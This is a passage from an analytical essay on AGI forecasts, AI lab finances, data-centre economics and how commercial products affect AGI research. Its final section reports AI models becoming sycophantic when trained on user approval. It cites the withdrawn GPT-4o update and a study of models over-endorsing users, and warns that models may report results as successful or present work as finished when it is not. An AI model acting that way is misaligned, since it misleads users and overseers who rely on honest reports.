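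Kwa's date of about 2032 comes from a deliberately simple model with eight parameters, listed in METR's *Notes*. The model predates the Anthropic study by nine months, so he might choose different inputs now. The Metaculus date is also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because the Metaculus tests involve robotics. A system could do most of a lab's research years before a robot could assemble a model car from instructions.

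### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from the adoption of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in fields such as medicine or transport are harmful enough to justify caution. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity rose only after they had redesigned whole factories, about 40 years after the first power stations.

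They are also sceptical of benchmarks, because tasks that are easy to score tend to leave out what makes a job hard. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

AI has spread faster than electricity did in at least one respect, since about a billion people use ChatGPT. But using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it, and productivity statistics still show little effect. The argument for slow adoption is much weaker for AI research. A lab doesn't need permission from regulators or customers to use its own agents, and it can change its working methods in weeks. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about 2027 inside a lab while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most workplaces. They would still disagree about what happens next, because a superhuman researcher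 might find ways around some of the obstacles to adoption.

### How executives' predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Half right: agents went on sale, but the best completed 2.5% of freelance projects that October |
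| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI that works as "a sort of midlevel engineer", probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Doubtful: models finished coding tasks of several hours but needed supervision |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for the industry; Amodei said in October that it was true within Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely see" systems that find "novel insights" | End of 2026 | Correct |
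| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Far too low in mathematics |

People remember bold predictions that failed, so a list of well-known statements probably makes executives look worse than a random sample would, but the pattern is still informative. Executives did best on predictions about discoveries, where a computer can often check the result. They did worse on AI's effects inside companies and on general claims about surpassing human intelligence. The predictions about cures and the economy, most of which are not yet due, depend on slower changes.

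Amodei said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, he won't have been proved wrong, because "could" also allows for any later date.

Independent forecasters have also made large mistakes, usually by underestimating progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's newer panel gave AI a 60% chance of at least substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward, by 2040. The Lean-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge and Claude came about a year later.

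The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If Musk's "probably" in 2024 meant 70%, his miss scores 0.49. The 2.3% forecast, for an event that did happen, scores 0.95. A guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't show who forecasts better overall, but a cautious forecast can still be inaccurate.

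### Why name an early date?

An early date helps a company raise money, recruit researchers and persuade officials that the subject is urgent. If the date passes and the prediction hasn't come true, the speaker usually loses little, because investors have already committed their money and the company can name another year. Musk made much the same prediction twice, four years apart. Words such as "may" and "significant" reduce that loss further.

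Commercial incentives cannot explain all the early forecasts. The AI Futures Project sells no models, yet its date for a stronger system is earlier than OpenAI's. OpenAI also underestimated discoveries in 2026. Executives see unreleased models and internal results, so they may have good reasons for confidence that outsiders can't check. Independent forecasters have incentives too, since a dramatic scenario for 2027 attracts more readers than a cautious one for 2045.

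An executive's predicted date for AGI deserves more weight when it comes with a definition and a probability, and when being wrong would have serious consequences. Few statements meet that standard. Companies also have a financial reason to be optimistic. Servers bought in 2026 last about six years, so a company that expects AGI to pay for them needs it to arrive by about 2032, and preferably well before.

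## Could the products pay for the data centres without AGI?

Ordinary AI products could plausibly pay for one year of the build-out at its 2027 level. Paying for that much construction every year would probably require AI to take over much of the work people do now. Data centres that cost a trillion dollars and last five years need about $530 billion of revenue a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling at a rate of about $118 billion a year in late 2026, and OpenAI's sales had stopped growing.

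### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, beating its own target of $10 billion, but spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $21 billion. About $19 billion went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to a Financial Times breakdown relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Without the research and development, OpenAI would have spent about $15 billion and still lost money.

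In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI projected that it would spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, with free cash flow totalling minus $278 billion. It expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. In February it had given investors a spending figure of about $600 billion, though that may have covered compute alone (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The projected cash shortfall had shrunk from about $305 billion in May. Spending can rise while the shortfall shrinks because partners finance much of the construction.

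OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 77% a year for four years to reach $350 billion. At that rate, it would total about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030. The computing bill would exceed that total by nearly $100 billion, and staff pay would be extra.

OpenAI's revenue was in line with its plan in the third quarter of 2026. Sales reached $10 billion, almost triple those of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But its adjusted losses also widened (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Landymore (*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026) puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned, only slightly less than the $2.62 it spent in 2025.

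OpenAI's growth then stopped, with annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's forecast. Even that figure is generous, because OpenAI calculates it partly by projecting recent usage over a year. In October the company had expected at least $70 billion by the end of December, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown to the cool reception of the newest model.

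Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, especially after GPT-6 lifted sales sharply in September. But if revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, OpenAI would have to grow by 91% in each of the next three years to hit its 2030 figure.

OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). It expects to use $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and $40 billion in 2027. At that rate the cash would last about three years, but it covers less than half of the $278 billion shortfall. Investors or lenders must provide the rest, and they have become harder to persuade. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised about $11 billion.

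### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic is much closer to covering its own costs. The table combines figures from its prospectus, as Rijo reports them, with the compute costs given earlier.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | about $3.3bn | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | nearly $10bn | −$0.6bn |
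| Nine months | $33.2bn | about $19bn | −$1.3bn |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Compute rented at short notice costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth also slowed, from 144% to 47%.

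Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a far larger net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, of which $94 billion is an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

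Anthropic's commitments are a more serious matter. Press totals differ because each counts different contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also counts SpaceX and smaller providers, and gives a second total that includes chip leases. Forlini adds an estimate for later capacity to the deals already signed.

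The highest early totals probably come from adding separate disclosures in the first prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by June 30, followed by about $245 billion of new or amended agreements. These total $832 billion, but some contracts appear more than once. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own total in November and soon raised it slightly.

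| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276bn | Minimum payments to three cloud companies | Sean |
| $475bn | Cloud computing from all the main providers | Kahn |
| $542–567bn | $417bn of signed deals, plus $125–150bn for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750bn | The $475bn plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $832bn | Purchases, leases and later deals, with some overlap | Sum of figures from Global Data Center Hub |
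| $900.9bn | All purchase commitments and leases, as of November 10 | EconoTimes |

The last total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under contracts without a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But about $214 billion of the total belongs to deals that still depend on some condition or include a right to terminate.

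The timing of the payments matters more than their total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due by 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments. To keep compute costs at or below 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need $118 billion of revenue that year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average $117 billion a year, which would require about $195 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio.

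That is nearly three times Anthropic's present size, but smaller than Google's search business, which brings in about $253 billion a year without AGI. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic decides how much compute to buy by planning for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. If the company has kept to that rule, it believes it can pay these bills even if its more dramatic forecasts about AI are wrong.

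### The cloud companies run short of cash

The companies that own the data centres have other income, but the build-out is now consuming it. On August 27 the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The agency expects their free operating cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029.

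The four biggest spenders still had positive free cash flow in the year to September 2026. S&P's forecast also covers Oracle and SpaceX, and it includes the heavy spending planned for the last quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a similar projection from June that the four companies' and Oracle's combined cash capex would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

A company can be profitable and still have negative cash flow, because depreciation spreads the cost of servers over several years. It can borrow to cover the shortfall as long as lenders expect the servers to bring in enough revenue to justify their cost. S&P expects cash flow to start recovering in 2028, as revenue grows faster and capital spending grows more slowly. That forecast assumes that customer demand will grow. S&P is also monitoring overcapacity and debt-like contracts.

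### How much revenue does a trillion dollars need?

An owner who pays for a data centre wants the money back, plus a return on whatever is still tied up in it. If the asset earns the same amount every year, the necessary annual charge is

charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly return and n is the lifetime in years. For a lifetime of five years and a return of 10%, the fraction is 0.264. One-fifth of the cost each year repays the original sum, and the remaining 0.064 provides the return. A trillion dollars of assets therefore has to yield $264 billion a year.

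Revenue must be higher, since it also has to cover electricity, staff, research and sales. If half of revenue is left after those costs, the owner and its tenants together need $528 billion a year from AI's end customers. The table shows the revenue needed for other lifetimes and shares.

| Lifetime | Annual charge | 30% left after other costs | 50% left | 70% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402bn | $1,340bn | $804bn | $574bn |
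| 5 years | $264bn | $879bn | $528bn | $377bn |
| 6 years | $230bn | $765bn | $459bn | $328bn |
| 8 years | $187bn | $625bn | $375bn | $268bn |

The share of revenue left after other costs depends mostly on how much the labs spend. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A trillion dollars would build about 26 of them, and operating them would cost about $24 billion a year. Most of the other half of revenue would go to the labs' researchers, sales staff and other expenses.

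Using a single lifetime for all the assets is also too simple, because buildings outlast chips. If 65% of the money goes on equipment that lasts five years and 35% on buildings that last 20, the annual charge falls from $264 billion to $213 billion, and the necessary revenue falls to $425 billion. Delay raises the charge, because assets that earn nothing in the first of their five years must yield $347 billion in each of the remaining four, almost a third more than the original $264 billion.

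Subscriptions at $100 a month would bring in $528 billion a year if 440 million workers paid for them. That is an enormous market, but not an absurd one if the tools save each worker a few hours a month. Some of the money would come from advertising instead, since Meta and Google also use AI chips to sell more ads. Part of their capital spending is also unrelated to AI.

But a trillion dollars is only one year's spending. If the companies spent that much every year, they would soon own five years' worth of working equipment, and the charge would be $1.32 trillion a year. Revenue would have to reach $2.64 trillion a year, or 2.2 billion subscriptions at $100 a month, which is more than the number of office workers in the world. Permanent spending at the 2027 level therefore makes sense only if customers will pay much more per worker, which they might do for agents that complete whole projects.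 Such agents would have to replace or multiply a great deal of paid work, though they wouldn't strictly have to be AGI.

### What could go wrong

The calculation assumes that a chip earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. If newer chips cut its income by 20% a year, a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn $377 billion in its first year. So far the opposite has happened, and rental prices for AI processors rose by about 30% in early 2026. But that rise came from a shortage, which the build-out is meant to end.

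Power contracts make the problem worse. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom, a chip designer, for five years, while some of its power and facility agreements run for 20. Some are "take-or-pay" contracts, under which Anthropic pays even for capacity it doesn't use, and it bears uncapped fuel costs. An owner of unwanted chips can lease them to someone else, but a gas plant built beside a data centre may have no other customer if the data centre is empty.

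Anthropic's own customers have made few promises of this kind. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that at the end of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Services that charge by usage brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers can also demand lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which is small compared with the $5.4 billion increase. A longer price war would do more damage because it would move the company toward the 30% column in the table above.

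Sceptics also worry that suppliers are financing their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker lends a lab $10 billion, which the lab spends on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything. The arrangement is sound if the lab later earns enough to repay the loan. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both the loan and a major customer.

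Anthropic has several such arrangements. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic's notes by 2025, and Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion. According to Forlini, potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon in 2026 comes to $77 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $900.9 billion of commitments, so suppliers' money can get construction started, but customers will have to pay for most of it. The greater danger is that a lab's failure would leave its landlords, lenders and chip suppliers with bad debts all at once.

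### Can growth close the gap?

The best reply to the sceptics is how fast revenue has risen. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and its compute costs rose much more slowly. A company whose sales grow that fast can honour contracts that look reckless given its current revenue.

OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $68 billion in revenue add up to $118 billion, which would have to grow 4.5-fold to reach $528 billion. If their combined revenue doubles each year, it will reach that level early in 2029. If it grows by 50% a year, it will take until the summer of 2030, when equipment bought in mid-2027 will be about three years into its five-year life. The owners would then have to make up the earlier shortfall in the last two years or accept a lower return. The two labs don't have to earn the whole sum, since other companies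 also sell AI, but they rent a large share of the newest capacity.

Funding for the next year or two looks secure, at least for Anthropic. It had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised $81 billion when it went public in November. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But OpenAI's autumn shows the risk of extrapolating growth rates too far. One disappointing model left its sales a fifth below forecast, and its contracts did not shrink to match.

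### Does the spending show a belief in AGI?

A company that expects AGI by 2028 needs as many chips as it can get, and so does one that expects a billion people to run agents all day. The size of the build-out therefore doesn't prove that the companies expect AGI, though people often treat it as proof. Spending is better evidence than talk, but it can only distinguish between beliefs that would lead to different spending.

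A company can also invest while thinking AGI is unlikely. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would earn $80 billion, in today's money, from ordinary products, and AGI would add a further $1 trillion. The expected value exceeds the cost if the probability of AGI is above 2%, so an executive would build whether they gave AGI a 5% chance or were certain of it. A company such as Google also has a defensive motive, because losing search to a rival would cost it more than leaving some servers idle.

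OpenAI's plan for $350 billion of revenue in 2030 is extremely ambitious for a software company, but it is only a little over 1% of US economic output. AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, should be worth far more. Either OpenAI expects to capture little of that value, or the plan it gave to a business partner does not depend on having AGI by then. Amodei's tenth-percentile rule also suggests a plan meant to work with ordinary growth. The heads of both labs may sincerely expect much more, but they have reason to show lenders a plan that doesn't need it.

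Share prices allow a similar check. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. An investor who wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2.2 trillion four years later. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $88 billion a year. Alphabet already earns more than that. The price could therefore reflect a belief that Anthropic will become another Alphabet, or a small chance of something much bigger.

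### What interest rates add

Bond markets offer a test that doesn't depend on any one company. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set it out in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which began as an essay in 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have less reason too. Either belief should make lenders demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

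r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not surviving to spend the money, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would add about five percentage points to the rate.

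Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries and periods with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. They concluded that long-term rates in early 2023 were much too low for investors to have been expecting either kind of transformation soon. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields in the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. This second result is weaker because there were only a few releases and other news also moves bonds.

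Low interest rates are good evidence that most investors did not confidently expect AGI at the time, but weak evidence about whether they were right. Rates would hardly have changed if investors had put the chance of AGI at 2% or 5%. Rates have since become harder to interpret, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres push them up whatever those companies believe about AGI, while workers who fear for their jobs may save more and push them down.

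If most people believed AGI was coming, the build-out would be harder to finance, because lenders and shareholders would want higher returns. If they wanted 20% instead of 10%, the annual charge on a trillion dollars of five-year assets would rise from $264 billion to $334 billion, and the revenue needed from $528 billion to about $670 billion.

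## Do commercial products help or hinder the pursuit of AGI?

Some products probably bring AGI closer, and coding agents are the strongest candidates. They earn a lot of money and help a lab see where its models fail at work much like its own. AI companions earn little and reveal little about those failures. For every product, the case for using chips to serve customers weakens as AGI gets nearer, because turning revenue into more chips takes time.

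### One more chip for customers

The frontier labs already sell products while pursuing AGI, so it is at least possible to do both. A more useful question is whether AGI would arrive sooner or later if a lab moved one more chip, engineer or week of work from research to products. The answer can differ between labs and between products. For example, a lab's first product may speed up its research, while its tenth may slow it down.

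"Help" here means only that AGI arrives sooner. Whether products make AGI safer is a separate question. Altman defends releasing models in stages because, he says, society has to understand and absorb each level of capability before the next. He could be right even if the releases delayed AGI. And someone who thinks AGI is dangerous would consider it a drawback if a product brought AGI closer.

Whether a product helps or hinders the pursuit of AGI depends on the money it brings in, the chips it uses, what the lab learns from its customers, and the behaviour it rewards.

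### Money and the flywheel

The labs usually defend their products by saying that the revenue pays for research. OpenAI said in April 2026 that "more compute enables better models, better models drive more usage", and that usage improves products and brings in revenue, which the company reinvests in infrastructure. It calls this loop its flywheel.

Better models may not lead to more usage. OpenAI's Greg Brockman conceded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because somebody who uses ChatGPT as a search engine may not benefit from a smarter model. OpenAI's sales stayed flat in the autumn of 2026 while its models improved, which is consistent with that concern. Brockman expects agents to restore the link between better models and usage by letting ordinary users delegate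 harder work.

Even if every step works, the loop takes time. The following model is only an illustration, and it leaves out a great deal. A lab starts with 100 chips and gives customers a share s of its chips every year. Each chip that serves customers for a year earns enough to buy g new chips, which start work the next year and last until the end. Research gets all the other chips. Over N years, the total for research, in chip-years, is

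100 × (1 − s) × [1 + (1 + gs) + (1 + gs)² + … + (1 + gs)^(N−1)]

When s is very small, the bracket is close to N + gsN(N − 1)/2. The lab therefore loses about 100sN chip-years by serving customers and gains about 100gsN(N − 1)/2 from the chips they pay for. The gain is larger only if

g > 2/(N − 1)

| Years until AGI (N) | New chips that each customer-serving chip must buy in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
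| 2 | More than 2 |
| 3 | More than 1 |
| 5 | More than 0.5 |
| 11 | More than 0.2 |

If g is 1.5 and the lab gives customers 10% of its chips, research gets about 194 chip-years over two years instead of 200, but about 312 over three years instead of 300. The product therefore delays a lab that is two years from AGI but helps one that is three years away.

Labs rent most of their chips, which makes the condition stricter over long periods. Suppose investors pay for the same 100 chips every year, and each chip that serves customers earns enough to rent g extra chips for the following year only. A lab N years from AGI that uses a share s of its chips to serve customers gives up that share in all N years and gains gs in N − 1 of them, so products help only if g exceeds N/(N − 1). That threshold is 2 for a lab two years from AGI and 1.25 for one five years away, and it is always above 1, so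 a chip that serves customers must earn more than its own rent.

Anthropic's commercial products seem to bring in much more money for compute than they use. Less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion and costs other than compute were about $8.1 billion, which left $8.2 billion for compute. Each dollar spent on compute for customers therefore brought in at least $2.70 to spend on compute.

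By one reckoning, OpenAI's products used up money in 2025 that could have gone to research. The company had revenue of $13 billion and about $7 billion of costs other than research and inference, which left about $6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8 billion on inference, so each dollar spent on inference brought back about 75 cents.

These are averages, and they may not hold for decisions at the margin. OpenAI's business customers may well bring in several times what it costs to serve them, while its free users cover almost none of their cost. Brockman calls the billion users "an investment" that will pay off as models improve, and advertising has since begun to earn some money from them.

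Outside investors complicate the flywheel argument because they can pay for research directly. OpenAI raised $122 billion from them in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. That is about a fortieth of OpenAI's sum, which suggests that investors pay far more for a lab with customers, though the comparison is rough because Safe Superintelligence was also much younger and smaller. OpenAI's revenue may have mattered less as a source of funding than as a way to attract investors.

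Anthropic's history fits the flywheel better. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October 2026, so customers have paid for most of its spending so far. The investors' money was still useful, because few cloud companies would sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that had no cash reserves.

### When products and research want the same chips

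The clearest public example of a product taking chips from research is the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. So many people used it to turn photographs into cartoons that OpenAI ran short of chips. Brockman later said the company had made "very painful decisions" to move a lot of compute from research to meet the demand. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports. Altman also said OpenAI had borrowed compute from research and slowed down some features, according to Okemwa, in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Neither man said how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long, so the effect on research is unknown.

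The shortage also kept research results from customers. In August 2025 Altman said OpenAI had models better than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, Fortune (2025) reported. Executives raising money for data centres have an obvious reason to talk about shortages, but the image generator story is more believable than most such claims because it includes an admission that OpenAI set back its own research.

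A year later, on March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. A spokesperson linked the decision to growing demand for compute and said the team would work on simulating the physical world for robots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, adds that Sora used a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that people in the industry thought it was behind its rivals. OpenAI also gave up a $1 billion deal with Disney.

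Dropping Sora freed relatively little money for the pursuit of AGI. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). That is $365 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Training new video models would have added to that cost. Some of the freed chips also went to other customers, since OpenAI said the change would help it serve "enterprises and developers".

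Brockman gave a better reason for dropping Sora in an April interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said the Sora models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so progress on one did little for the other. OpenAI kept its image generator, another consumer product that uses a lot of chips, because it runs on the GPT architecture. On this account, OpenAI sorts products by whether they share technology with its main models, and a product that does takes less away from research. The decision to drop Sora may not be final, since by October The Information had published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

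Brockman also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and would not have enough compute even for those two. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kim that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets chips.

Competition for chips could get much worse as agents spread. In June 2026, Brockman guessed that 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. If all of ChatGPT's users moved to agents, the number of agent users would rise 50- to 100-fold. OpenAI would then have to limit agent use or take chips from research, unless agents became far cheaper to run or those users paid for them.

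Serving customers takes less compute away from research than a simple count of chips suggests, because a lab can run experiments on chips that customers leave idle. People use chatbots and office agents more by day than by night, and a lab needs enough chips for the busiest hour. If that hour takes 100 chips and the average hour takes 60, the lab has an average of 40 chips free for experiments. Not every experiment can stop and start this way, and a large training run needs its chips without interruption. Anthropic's accounts also show that a lab can have one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world and still keep more than two-thirds of its compute for other work.

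### What do customers teach the models?

OpenAI now describes learning as part of its flywheel. Its *Building abundant intelligence* lists "real-world feedback" alongside revenue among the results of adoption. The claim is plausible, but how much a lab learns depends on what its customers are doing.

A lab can learn from customers directly, by training on their conversations, or indirectly, by noticing where its models fail and building practice tasks around those failures. Direct learning is limited because AI companies commonly promise business customers that they will not train on their data by default, and Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts. Anthropic still became a leader in coding, which suggests that indirect learning can be enough.

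Brockman's account of OpenAI's coding models shows how the indirect route works. He told Kantrowitz that the models had excellent results in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messier code of real companies, and that Anthropic got ahead as a result. From about the middle of 2025, an OpenAI team looked for the kinds of messiness missing from its models' training. It then gathered training data and built environments in which a model could be trained on real software work, including being interrupted "in weird ways".

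Coding suits this method because, as with proofs in Lean, a computer can test the answers. Once a lab knows what kind of problem its model fails at, it can generate thousands of similar ones to train it on. Coding skill also carries over to AI research, since an agent that learns to find bugs in a bank's software is better prepared to find them in a training run.

Conversations with an AI companion have no such test. If a user says she has quarrelled with her sister, no computer can grade the reply. The lab can measure whether she approves of it and whether she keeps talking, so a model trained on those measures learns to please her and hold her attention. It may also learn something more useful, because people who talk to a companion for months want it to remember them, and long-term memory is still a weakness of the best models. But despite its devoted users, Character.AI came to depend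 on models that others had trained. If companion conversations taught models general skills, the company should have been among the first to benefit.

AI labs don't always need customers to make progress, even where customers are useful. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, some three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use an early version of ChatGPT. It had some experience of customers from selling access to earlier models since 2020, but ChatGPT contributed nothing to GPT-4's abilities. The mathematical proofs of October 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A lab can set its own exercises when a computer can mark the answers, but it learns more from customers about work whose difficulties nobody has written down.

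Some product work may also go out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's staff wrote sets of instructions, called skills, to show its models how to do things properly inside the company. Brockman compared the skills to training wheels and said a number of them made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself. Engineers who spend a year fitting a model to one kind of customer may therefore contribute little to the next model, unless they also turn what they learn into training tasks.

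### How pleasing users can make a model worse

Labs train chatbots partly on people's reactions. Users or paid raters compare answers or press a thumbs-up button, and a second model learns to predict which answers people will like. The lab then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well with the second model. This works when people prefer good answers. But suppose 70% of users approve when a chatbot praises their bad business plan and only 50% approve when it points out the flaw. Even though nobody at the lab wants it, training for approval will push the chatbot towards praise.

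Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI wrote the following month that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Users complained, and within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update, so user feedback helped correct the flattery it had probably helped cause.

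The incentive has persisted since that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that relied on ratings or repeat visits would have concluded that the flattering model was the better product. Claude carries no advertisements and isn't meant as a companion, but it also agrees too readily with people about their relationships, so advertising and companionship can't be the only causes.

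Flattery matters for AGI because a model that tells people what they want to hear makes a poor researcher. It might report that an experiment worked because its user hoped it would. Where tests exist, a lab can limit the damage by training the model on test results instead of people's approval. But Brockman says OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for consumers and businesses alike. Sharing one system saves money and chips, and the same reasoning led OpenAI to keep its image generator and drop Sora. It also means habits learned from pleasing ChatGPT's users could reach the model that helps with research.

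Paying a lab for finished work gives it better incentives, but customers who can't easily check the work also pay for work that only looks finished, like GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture.

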